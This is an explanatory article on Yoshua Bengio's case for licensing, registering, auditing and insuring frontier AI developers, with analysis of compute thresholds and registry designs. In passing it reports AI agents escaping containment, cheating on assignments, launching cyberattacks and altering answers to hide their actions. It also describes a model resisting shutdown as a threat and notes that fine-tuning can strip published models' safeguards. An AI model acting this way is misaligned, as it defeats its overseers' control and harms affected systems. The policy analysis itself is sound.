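# Yoshua Bengio's case for licensing, registration and liability for frontier AI developers

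## Background: Bengio, frontier models and the legal tools he reached for

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. It uses large networks of simple computing units that learn from data. He is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, the Quebec artificial intelligence institute, which grew out of a laboratory he started in 1993, according to his profile, *Main titles and distinctions*. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Since July 2023 he has been asking governments to license the developers of the most powerful AI systems, register their models, have independent auditors examine them and make developers pay for the harm they cause. He later called for compulsory liability insurance as well.

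Bengio had worked on AI ethics for years, mostly on discrimination and autonomous weapons, but had thought the larger dangers too distant to affect his research. *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, his essay of August 2023, describes what changed his mind. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. GPT-4 then showed progress in deliberate reasoning, which he had thought was missing, and as far as he could tell OpenAI had mainly added computing power and training. He had expected human-level AI, meaning systems that match or beat people at most cognitive tasks, to take decades to centuries. He now estimated 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence, and asked what would follow if it took only a few. This is one expert's judgement,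 and he concedes in the essay that neither mathematical models nor past experience can settle the matter. He decided in 2023 to give the rest of his career to reducing catastrophic AI risks, according to *Yoshua Bengio*, a biography on the site of LawZero, the research organisation that grew out of this change of direction in 2025.

Bengio wants the law to reduce three dangers, which he described to a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023). The first is misuse. A system that can help design a medicine can also help someone design a pathogen, and it lowers the skill they need to do so. The second is accidental harm. His examples range from a lending algorithm that treats people of colour unfairly to a military operator who trusts a subtly faulty system during a nuclear scare. The third is loss of control. An AI system pursuing a goal may treat being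 switched off as an obstacle, and a sufficiently capable system might be able to prevent its own shutdown.

The law handles accidents better than attacks, and loss of control worst of all. After an accident there is usually someone to sue and a loss to measure. After an attack, the culprit may have no money, and the victims would have to argue that the developer should have stopped him. Loss of control is the hardest case because compensation is worth little if the damage is irreversible. Bengio thinks people tend to close loopholes only after something has exploited them, and that with AI beyond human ability there may be few chances to do so. There is disagreement about how near this danger is. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that Bengio chaired for some thirty governments and international bodies, judged in February 2026 that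 AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously.

### Frontier models and computing power

Bengio aims most of his proposals at frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. A model's developer is the company or body that trains it, as distinct from the businesses and people who use it.

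*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, defined frontier models more narrowly, as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Its 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies. They chose "could" deliberately, because abilities sometimes appear abruptly as models grow and users keep finding new ones after release. A rule that required proof of danger would therefore often apply only after the model was released. They left out specialised programs, even dangerous ones such as software for designing toxic molecules, because they thought more targeted rules suited those better.

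A regulator therefore needs some sign that a model deserves attention before anyone knows what it can do, and the usual candidate is the computing power used to train it. During training, a model processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its units influence one another. According to Bengio and colleagues, the main stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training on this scale leaves records, including purchase orders, electricity bills and usage logs.

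The unit of account is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. One method of counting under the European Union's AI Act multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, and U the share of that peak which the chips achieved. *Thomson* (2026), a technical paper on a family of models of that name, gives an example. The larger model took about 88,000 chip-hours, in which the chips would have performed 7.1 × 10²³ operations at full speed. Using measured utilisation, the team estimated 4.6 × 10²³ operations, less than a twentieth of the 10²⁵ at which the EU's stricter duties begin. Assuming 30% utilisation throughout would have more than halved the estimate. The quantity can therefore be measured, but a good measurement depends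 on records that the developer keeps.

A compute threshold is a number of training operations above which a legal duty applies. Anderljung and colleagues mentioned 10²⁶ as a possible first filter, which was perhaps more than anyone had used for a single model by mid-2023. They wanted the scope refined over time, since better data and algorithms can produce the same ability with less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical means of checking the figures developers report, or whether they have reported every training run.

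How a developer releases a model also shapes the legal argument. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send in requests can watch for abuse, correct faults and cut people off. If it publishes the weights, making the model "open-weight", anyone can download, run and alter the model, and no one can recall the copies. A hosting site can take down its own copy, which stops casual users but not people who have already saved the file. Anderljung and colleagues cite LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023 and made available only to researchers who applied. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites, against Meta's terms.

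Publication also lets users disable or weaken most safeguards. Someone with the weights can switch off the filters around a model and, with modest further training, undo much of what the developer did to make it refuse dangerous requests. But publication also lets universities, small companies and poorer countries study and adapt models they could never afford to train, and run them without sending private data to anybody. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag between advanced open-weight models and the best closed ones at only several months. A regulator who withdraws permission for an open-weight model after release can punish the developer, but cannot take the model out of use.

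### Five legal tools, from registration to insurance

In the spring of 2023, Bengio told the BBC that governments should register AI developers and govern them much as they govern drug companies and aircraft makers, according to the newsletter item *AI Godfather Yoshua Bengio Expresses His AI Doubts*. Those industries are subject to several kinds of rules at once, which take effect at different times.

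Of the three tools, registration applies earliest and requires the least of developers. They must tell a public authority that a model exists, who holds it and some basic facts about it, without needing anyone's permission. Car registration works the same way. It doesn't test whether an owner drives well, but it lets police trace a car after a hit-and-run. A register of frontier models would likewise prevent little by itself, but it would give officials a list of whom to question. They largely lacked such a list in 2023, when public knowledge of these models came mostly from private trackers and company announcements.

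Licensing adds a requirement to get permission, which the authority can refuse or later withdraw. A company may not sell a new medicine, for example, until a regulator has reviewed its trials. For AI, the law could require a developer to get a licence before training, possessing or releasing a frontier model. The choice matters because a licence required only for release does nothing to prevent the theft of a model's weights before then.

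In an independent audit, a party that the developer does not control examines the developer's models or safety procedures. Outside accountants do something similar every year when they check listed companies' books against a published standard. An audit can supply the evidence for a licensing decision. The law can also require an audit without requiring a licence, in which case the pressure on the developer comes from whoever reads the findings.

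The choice between licensing and lighter rules determines who bears the burden of proof, and so who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. A licence requires the developer to show that its model is safe enough, whereas without one the developer may go ahead unless the state shows that the model is dangerous. Nobody can yet test the technology thoroughly, so the evidence is normally inconclusive, and the burden of proof may settle most cases by itself. Bengio's preference for precaution is plain from a story he retells in the August essay about two physicists in 1939. Enrico Fermi, who gave a nuclear chain reaction a 10% chance, thought the conservative course was to play the possibility down. Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions.

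Liability applies after harm has occurred, through tort law, the part of civil law that lets an injured person claim compensation from whoever wronged them. The ordinary standard is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. If a shopkeeper leaves a wet floor unmarked and a customer slips and breaks a wrist, the customer can sue, but must prove that a careful shopkeeper would have acted differently and that the fall caused the injury. Under strict liability, the injured person doesn't have to prove a lack of care. In many jurisdictions, a demolition firm whose explosives crack a neighbour's wall must pay for the damage however cautious it was, though the neighbour must still prove that the blast caused it. The difference could be large for AI, because the developer holds the evidence about how much care it took, and there is little settled custom for judging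 what care is reasonable.

Lawsuits come after the harm, but the prospect of them can change a developer's behaviour beforehand, provided the developer could pay what a court might award. Compulsory insurance partly addresses the problem of developers who couldn't pay. It legally requires them to hold cover for harm to others before they can operate, as most countries require of drivers. A pedestrian hit by a driver with no money still receives compensation, at least up to the policy's limit. Because the insurer's own money is at stake, it has a reason to charge dangerous drivers more.

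### The law in mid-2023

Very little of this applied to frontier developers when Bengio went to Washington. No federal statute required them to register a model, get a licence or allow an audit. The European Union's AI Act and Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act were still bills.

General law did apply. In April 2023 four federal bodies, including the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), jointly declared that their existing powers covered automated systems like any other practice. The FTC's chair, Lina Khan, said in the announcement that there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books" (CFPB, 2023). Those powers concern matters such as fraud, unfair competition and discrimination in lending or hiring. Officials could use them to pursue a bank whose software rejected applicants because of race, but nobody had the job of checking,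 before release, whether a new model could help a novice make a weapon.

People harmed by an AI product could also sue in negligence or under product liability, which holds manufacturers responsible for defective goods. The outcome of such suits was uncertain because courts had not settled whether a chatbot's output came from a "product", or whether developers were protected by Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online services from claims over material other people post. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had just introduced a bill to deny that protection in cases about generative AI, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Senate Judiciary Committee Seeks Guidance on Effective AI Regulation* (2023).

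All the measures aimed specifically at frontier models were voluntary. On 21 July 2023, four days before Bengio testified, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made a set of pledges at the White House. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) lists eight commitments. The companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts red-team major new models, which means deliberately trying to draw out dangerous behaviour. The tests were to cover help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and a model's capacity to copy itself. The companies also promised to guard unreleased weights against theft, share information about risks with one another and with governments, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and publish what each significant new model could and could not do. Finally, they promised to label AI-generated sound and images,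 research social harms, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

Some of this resembles the tools Bengio wanted governments to make compulsory. External red-teaming is similar to an audit, and the published reports would contain much of the information a register might. But the companies were to design the tests themselves, and no public authority gained a right to inspect the results or hold back a release. Where the pledges mentioned particular models, they covered only those more powerful overall than any already released, which excluded GPT-4 and its contemporaries. The pledges made no provision for compensating anyone. About the closest thing to a sanction was that the FTC might have pursued a company for deception if it advertised a safeguard it did not have.

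The Biden administration called the pledges "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies meant them to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced further signatories that September. Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing on 25 July at which Bengio appeared, said many of the commitments were unenforceable and rather unspecific. He wanted legislation that would create duties a court could enforce.

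## What Bengio has asked for since July 2023

Bengio testified on 25 July 2023 alongside Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. His long written testimony listed twelve measures and barely mentioned liability. In the much shorter statement he read out, he cut most of the list and raised liability near the start.

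### Four factors that governments can influence

Bengio began the written testimony by grouping the conditions an AI system needs to do great harm into four factors. He called them choke points because a government can make the harm less likely by tightening control over any one of them.

Access covers who can use or modify powerful systems, how many people can, and what rules they follow. Bengio compared the people with access to airline pilots and holders of security clearances, a small group selected for skill and trustworthiness. He also acknowledged that limiting access can concentrate power in a few unelected people or large companies.

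Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system does and what its operators and society want from it. Bengio compared it to a problem with contracts. A company cannot list every circumstance in its contract with a supplier, so the supplier may follow the wording and still defeat the contract's purpose. People who set goals for an AI system have the same difficulty, and nobody has solved it. He therefore wanted tests of alignment, for example by independent auditors, and a ban on powerful systems "that are not convincingly safe".

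Bengio used "raw intellectual power" to mean how well a system understands the world and makes plans. That ability depends on algorithms, computing power and data, all of which a government could monitor and perhaps restrict. "Scope of actions" covers what the system can affect, directly through the internet or indirectly through people, and how well society can defend itself. For example, a system that controls weapons can do far more damage than one that runs a building's heating.

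The table below groups Bengio's twelve measures by factor. The grouping is not his, and a few measures would fit in more than one row.

| Factor | Measures on Bengio's list |
|---|---|
| Access | Licences for companies and people with access to highly capable systems; source code and trained models restricted to licensed organisations |
| Misalignment | Records of development and safety analysis at every stage, for auditors to check; strict rules or bans on advanced systems prone to forming their own goals |
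| Raw intellectual power | Registration of models above a compute threshold; tracking of training datasets; ethics boards for research that could bring rapid advances |
| Scope of actions | Limits on AI systems' use of the internet and other tools; screening of dangerous requests; labels on AI-generated content; in-person identity checks for social media and email accounts; controls on biotechnology companies' data and organisms |

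Several of the scope measures would have affected social networks and biotechnology companies more than AI developers. Individuals as well as companies would have needed licences, as the comparison with pilots suggests. Bengio wanted a substantial fraction of licence holders to be bound, through public funding or public-interest goals, to spread the benefits, so that the holders would not become a small group of corporations.

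He left open the hardest details, which were the compute threshold, the level of competence above which access to a model would require a licence, and which American agency would decide. He gave reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, as an example of a method to restrict or ban in highly advanced systems. OpenAI had already used a form of it on ChatGPT, so the effect of such a rule would have depended largely on which systems counted as highly advanced.

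The list came after broader requests for regulation, safety research and work on countermeasures against AI systems that escape control or serve malicious people. Bengio wanted regulators to scrutinize AI more closely than medicines, transport or nuclear power, and to use criminal law against dangerous systems. Countries would agree on minimum standards, enforce them at home and put up trade barriers against countries that did not comply. He also proposed a treaty and a United Nations agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. He mentioned liability once, in brackets, when asking what incentives developers have to act with care, and did not mention insurance.

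### The shorter request at the hearing

In the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Bengio went quickly through the four factors and then called for "regulatory frameworks and liability incentives that bolster safety", preferably within months. People and organisations would need licences, which would carry standard duties to assess and reduce potential harm and to allow independent audits. Governments would restrict systems whose risks were unacceptable. He left registration and the ban on particular training methods out of these spoken remarks.

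Bengio did not explain what he meant by liability incentives or say who would sue and what they would have to prove. The subject came up again when Senator Blumenthal, the chair, argued that agencies often become captives of the industries they regulate and that the public's right to sue is a good check on this. He asked the witnesses to endorse the idea and noted for the record that they were nodding.

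Blumenthal had opened the hearing by naming licences and audits among the ideas on which he saw bipartisan agreement forming, and Russell also supported licensing. Amodei concentrated on tests that a model would have to pass before release. He did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one ran them, but he warned that the science of such testing was at an early stage. This was also a problem for Bengio's plan, because a licensing authority needs reliable tests to decide whether to grant a licence.

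He went further than his prepared remarks on two questions. Asked about election disinformation, he said an immediate fix was to stop releasing large pretrained models, because someone could cheaply adapt a published model to produce disinformation. He told the senators he had advocated open-source software for his whole career, but he repeated Hinton's question about whether anyone would allow open-source nuclear bombs if bombs were software. He wanted government to define which systems were dangerous and to keep updating the definition. Blumenthal also asked whether companies should have to report serious failures, as airlines and aircraft makers do, and Bengio answered "Absolutely". Three years later, incident reporting was among his main demands.

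Near the end of the hearing, Senator Hawley asked each witness for one or two things Congress should do immediately. Russell named a regulatory agency and a rule for taking misbehaving systems off the market. Bengio accepted both. The priority he added was safety research, not licensing, and he wanted it funded at the level the world spends on making AI more capable.

### "Maybe a factor of 100"

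That afternoon, when asked about countermeasures, Bengio said that regulation and liability would help a lot, and that by his calculations the right regulation could cut the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100". He uses "rogue AI" to mean a dangerous system that has escaped human control or that someone deliberately uses to cause harm.

He did not explain how he reached the hundredfold figure, and his written testimony contains no explanation either. He also did not give a starting probability, a time period or a list of the rules he had in mind. The remaining risk depends on the starting probability, since a hundredfold cut would turn a 10% risk into 0.1% but a 1% risk into 0.01%.

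The four factors suggest one way to arrive at such a figure, though Bengio did not say he used it. If a catastrophe requires all four conditions and they are independent, their probabilities multiply, so cutting each by a factor of 3.2 would cut the total probability by a factor of about 100 (3.2⁴ ≈ 105). But the conditions are probably not independent, because a more capable system is harder to check for misalignment and its owners have more reason to let it act on its own.

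Bengio added that regulation would not bring the risk to zero, especially the risk from bad actors who ignore the rules. Their share of the risk limits how much regulation can reduce the total. Suppose good regulation stopped every law-abiding developer from ever producing a rogue system but had no effect on anyone else. The total risk would fall a hundredfold only if rule-breakers had accounted for 1% of it or less. If they had accounted for 10%, it would fall tenfold at most. Controls on access could improve the result by making powerful models harder for rule-breakers to obtain, but they would not help with models that developers had already published. The hundredfold figure is best read as a measure of Bengio's confidence in regulation. He used it to argue that regulation was worthwhile and that governments should also fund countermeasures, in several non-profit laboratories run jointly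 with allied countries.

### From licensed people to proven systems

Nine days after the hearing, Bengio set different priorities. In *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told a working group of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the American president, that the first step should be talks with China on standards for managing AI risks. He said other countries would be easier to bring in once the United States and China had agreed. He did not mention licences, liability or insurance, but he referred the group to his Senate testimony for the detail, so an omission from one of his shorter texts is weak evidence that he had dropped an idea.

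*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a joint paper from October 2023 with Bengio as first author, called on governments to make companies legally liable for harms from frontier systems that they could reasonably foresee and prevent, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Liability had earlier appeared only as an aside in brackets, but it was now a separate demand, shared by three Turing Award winners and a Nobel laureate. The paper also attracted people who had kept away from earlier warnings. TIME reported that Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley professor who had not signed previous open letters, preferred this one's cautiously optimistic tone.

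Bengio asked for stricter rules when he wrote alone. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023), written for a Senate forum on AI risk held on 6 December, he mainly recommended that developers of potentially catastrophic systems be required to demonstrate that a system will be safe before they fully train it and again before they deploy it. Officials would grant authorisation only on good scientific evidence. He did not use the word "licence", but this authorisation amounts to one because officials could refuse it.

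In July 2023, Bengio proposed licensing mainly people and organisations, much as pilots are licensed. By December, he wanted developers to need permission for each particular system, based on evidence about that system, so even a company with an excellent record could be refused. He thought this would give companies a strong reason to invest in safety research, since they could not proceed without its results.

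He also asked for a one-way off-switch that a regulator could trigger. He thought a developer might not unplug a dangerous system itself, because it might be unscrupulous or earning too much from the system. He wanted a regulator to decide whether a company could publish the weights of a powerful model. He welcomed President Biden's October 2023 executive order as a start on registering such models, but pointed out that it imposed no controls on them.

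Bengio's December statement mentions neither liability nor insurance. He did not explain why, but the forum's full title included "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", and compensation would be of little use in such scenarios. He had signed the October paper six weeks earlier, so he is unlikely to have changed his mind about liability.

### The joint paper in *Science*

In May 2024 *Science* published a revised version of the joint paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024). Its 25 authors included the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and several researchers at Chinese universities. They called it a short consensus paper. It is a compromise as well as the fullest statement of the package from this period.

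"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety, and asks large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It calls for regulators to require registration, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Outside auditors would get deep access to models from the start of development, and could retrain a model to see what it might do if others modified it. Developers would carry the burden of proof through safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system will keep risks within set limits. Developers and owners would be legally liable for foreseeable and preventable harm.

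Experts disagree about how fast AI will advance, and a law strict enough for rapid progress could be far too strict for slow progress. The paper proposed rules that take effect automatically when AI systems reach certain capabilities. If progress is slow, the strict requirements never apply, so even people who doubt the danger can accept the law.

But such a rule depends on noticing that a model has reached the milestone. Bengio and colleagues concede that current tests can sometimes reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a model that fails a test may succeed in a slightly different setting or after some improvement. The rule could then take effect too late. To allow for this, they recommended large safety margins, which make the rules stricter again and give up part of the compromise.

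The paper differs from Bengio's own statements most on licensing. It says governments "must be prepared to license" the development of exceptionally capable future systems, such as autonomous ones that could evade human control. Governments should start building the capacity to do so immediately, but could wait to require licences. In December Bengio had asked for authorisation of any system that might be catastrophic in the wrong hands, even if it could not act alone. The paper's softer wording probably reflects what 25 people could agree on, since Bengio kept asking for licences under his own name.

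His other writing in 2024 mostly developed positions he had already taken. *Government Interventions to Avert Future Catastrophic AI Risks* (Bengio, 2024) is an article in the *Harvard Data Science Review* based on his July 2023 testimony. In it he calls for strong democratic control of powerful AI, including any that governments hold. After seven months of chairing the international scientific report on AI safety, he returned to the objections to catastrophic risk in a blog post, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. The report sets out evidence but recommends no policies, so his demands appear only in what he writes and signs elsewhere. In 2024 he also supported California's SB 1047, a bill on safety duties for the largest models, and he has made his case to legislators in Ottawa.

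### Insurance, incidents and doubts about timing

By 2025 Bengio was also asking for compulsory liability insurance, though some of his public remarks had become milder. Hersey (2025), in *Govt action on AI risks is humanity's most important project, Bengio says*, reported on a talk in London that November. Bengio asked governments to make developers more open about how they manage risk and to give them incentives to take it seriously, and he suggested the European Union's AI Act as a possible model. Taken alone, the talk could suggest that he had dropped licensing in favour of transparency.

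In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September 2026, Bengio said that frontier AI "should be licensed like other critical technologies", and named medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. He also called for compulsory liability insurance, as in those fields. Developers would have to demonstrate to independent experts that a system was safe to train and safe to deploy, the same two stages as in his December 2023 statement. He extended the same requirement to companies that host frontier systems.

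The speech followed a run of incidents with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Bengio described agents that had escaped their containment to cheat on assignments, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide what they had done. These agents sound much like the future autonomous systems for which the *Science* paper reserved licensing. If his description is right, his position is now much closer to the paper's, because those systems have begun to arrive.

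Bengio now gave incident reporting much more attention, asking for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way of reporting such incidents. At the July 2023 hearing he had agreed to a senator's suggestion of incident reporting, and the joint paper had listed it among other duties. He also put more emphasis on the international side of his case. In an interview the same month, The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he compared the guardrails he wanted to nuclear arms controls.

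Two weeks later, Bengio wrote *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to researchers at the leading companies. In it he rejected the companies' argument that they are trapped in a race, called for a slowdown and asked staff who put safety first to resign. He did not expect governments to bring in sufficient regulation soon enough, even though the companies themselves were asking for it. He is now also working on an alternative through LawZero, which is developing AI meant to be safe by design. LawZero has received CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to The Korea Times.

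In the same letter he wrote that no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable. It is hard to see how a licensing authority could apply that standard literally, because it would effectively ban frontier models until someone could prove them safe. Medicines regulators approve drugs with known dangers when the benefits justify the risk. In 2023 Bengio had asked only for restrictions on systems with "unacceptable levels of risk".

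### The scientists' letter of October 2026

On 13 October 2026 Bengio and Hinton joined about 400 scientists from 34 countries in a narrower appeal. They proposed a new international body that would set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which should eventually become public, according to Reuters's *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). This registry differs from the registration Bengio proposed in 2023, which would give officials a list of models.

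The signatories wanted developers to isolate advanced models from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. They asked organisations that build or test such models to adopt strict containment immediately, while governments worked on formal rules. Six companies had signed a White House safety accord the month before, but it was voluntary and had no formal enforcement. The scientists did not think such promises were enough.

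They were worried because an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment that summer and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of other platforms. Riehl (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, calls this the first of a growing number of similar disclosures. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, told the news site BetaKit that the group drafted it after talking to people in both AI and computer security.

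LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign the letter. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and are little evidence of existential risk. He may be right about the cause, but this is a weak objection to the letter. Aviation authorities investigate and record accidents because most come from faults that engineers can correct, and a registry of containment failures would be useful for the same reason. His argument is stronger against licensing, because Bengio's case for it relies on the possibility of far worse events than any so far.

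Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, told Reuters a few days before the letter appeared that the existing AI Act could deal with the risks from rogue AI. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had suggested an international "technology stability board". As Riehl describes it, the board would take incident reports and regulate the testing and release of models, which would bring it closer to the licensing authority that Bengio has wanted since 2023.

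## Registration and independent audits

A board that regulated the release of frontier models would first have to know which models exist and who holds them. Bengio made this point to the Senate forum in December 2023, arguing that regulators must be able to enforce restrictions on AI development but could see little or nothing of the chips, data centres and trained models involved. "Governments know where uranium is," he wrote. He wanted them to know the same about very advanced models and the hardware used to train them, and to know whether anyone was using the models in ways that threatened national security or could produce an uncontrollable system.

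The comparison with uranium fits AI hardware better than it fits models. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and a theft reduces the owner's stock. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a register that was accurate when filed could be wrong a week later without anyone noticing. The problem is worst for open-weight models, as Bengio saw, because a register can show who made such a model but not who has it.

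### How a registry would work

In his July 2023 testimony, Bengio linked his request for registration to a proposal that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, had published two weeks earlier. A legal scholar who advised OpenAI, a former California Supreme Court judge and a technology publisher wrote the proposal, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. In it, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) argued that even AI companies could only guess what their rivals were building.

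Under their plan, developers would have to register a model once it crossed a threshold of capability and size, with size measured by parameters or training compute. They wanted the threshold slightly above GPT-4, which would have covered the next generation of models. Developers would describe the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office, for example in the Department of Commerce or the Department of Energy. Developers would not hand over the model or the data, and officials would keep the filing confidential.

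Enforcement would depend partly on customers. Nobody could lawfully deploy an unregistered model above the threshold or use its services, so a hospital buying access could ask the developer for evidence of registration. A developer that filed inadequate or deceptive information would face substantial penalties and could lose its registration, which would take the model off the market. This gives officials more power than one might expect from a registration scheme, but they could use it only against bad filings, so a developer that truthfully reported a dangerous model would have complied with the law.

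Officials could use the filings to enforce existing laws, such as export controls and restrictions on biological weapons, and would build expertise by reading them. Hadfield and colleagues expected most registrants to mean no harm. They thought the register would help by exposing companies that failed to register, since avoiding such a light duty would justify a closer look. They also described registration as a foundation for licensing, if governments later decided they needed it.

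*AI Model Registries* (2024), a fuller design by McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, proposes that developers report a qualifying model before they deploy it publicly. That is late, because a model can do damage during testing, as OpenAI's did when it escaped its test environment in 2026. The requirement would also miss any model a company keeps for its own staff. Bengio's version depended on training compute, so it would cover unreleased models, though he did not say how soon a developer would have to report. Governments have since adopted parts of the idea, including the reporting rule in President Biden's 2023 order and the notification duty in the EU's AI Act, and there have been requests for a registry in Ottawa.

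Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the Carnegie authors, later co-wrote *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a sceptical assessment of whether developers could comply with rules on disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and whether officials could enforce them. Most of the group were lawyers and computer scientists at Stanford.

Guha and colleagues' doubts about disclosure support keeping a register confidential. Incomplete disclosures can falsely reassure people. US Customs and Border Protection, for example, at first left a heavily used facial-recognition system out of its public inventory of AI uses. In several studies, advisers who had to disclose a conflict of interest gave more biased advice, and their clients felt less comfortable rejecting it. Guha and colleagues think disclosure helps most when private parties can use the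 information to make decisions, and registration helps most when officials can. By that test, most facts about a frontier model belong in a government register, since an export-control officer can act on a training-compute figure and an ordinary user can't.

Guha and colleagues' main objection to registration is that it looks simpler than it is, because someone has to check that the filings are true. In the United States, clinical trial sponsors must record their results in a federal database and can be fined thousands of dollars a day for reporting late. Yet almost 55% of the trials in one sample broke the rules, and officials avoided punishing anyone. Guha and colleagues also worry about volume, because Hugging Face held more than 120,000 models when they wrote. The number of models is a weak objection to a register of frontier models, which only a handful of companies can afford to train.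 It would matter more if a low threshold brought in smaller developers.

Guha and colleagues also found benefits to registration. Hedge funds misreported less after the law required them to register. A register would also give each model an official name, without which officials cannot tell whether two incident reports concern the same system.

They doubted, however, that registering models was the right answer to the threat of biological weapons. They found that Wikipedia gave information much like what students had drawn from chatbots in 2023, so they suggested controlling laboratory materials instead. Chatbots have improved so much since then that this comparison is now weak evidence. Controlling materials is still good advice, but it should be done alongside registering models.

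### The trouble with compute thresholds

Most registration proposals use training compute as a trigger, since nobody can test a model's abilities before it is trained. But the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year, because developers keep finding better training methods.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how much more. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

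capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the gain from adding compute without changing the method, and b is the quality of the method. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each family trained to one recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

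e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Suppose that a particular ability, such as giving expert help with a pathogen, took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2023. Three years later it would take

10²⁶ ÷ 6³ = 10²⁶ ÷ 216 ≈ 5 × 10²³

A model with the same ability as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would now need less than 1/200 as many, so a law that set its threshold at 10²⁶ in 2023 would miss it. The larger Thomson model used about this smaller amount, which a thousand chips can perform in less than four days. The cost of a given number of operations also falls by a factor of about 1.3 a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Together, these changes would reduce the cost of training from $100 million in 2023 to roughly $210,000 in 2026, which a university department could afford.

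The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues got estimates ranging from no fall to a fiftyfold fall a year, depending largely on which LLaMA family they used. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, gave a lower figure of threefold. The table applies each rate to the same starting point of 10²⁶ operations.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after three years | Time until 10²⁵ operations are enough |
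|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | Never |
| 3-fold | 4 × 10²⁴ | About 25 months |
| 6-fold | 5 × 10²³ | About 15 months |
| 50-fold | 8 × 10²⁰ | About 7 months |

The calculation also assumes that better methods help small training runs as much as large ones, which may be wrong. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations save little compute at small scale and much more at large scale. If so, the compute needed would fall quickly at first and then more slowly, and the smallest figures in the table are probably too low. But even at the threefold rate, the compute needed for the 2023 ability would be well below the threshold by 2026.

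Defenders of a fixed threshold can reasonably reply that a frontier register is meant to catch the newest abilities, not those of three years ago. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year over the past decade. If that growth continues, frontier models should stay above any fixed threshold.

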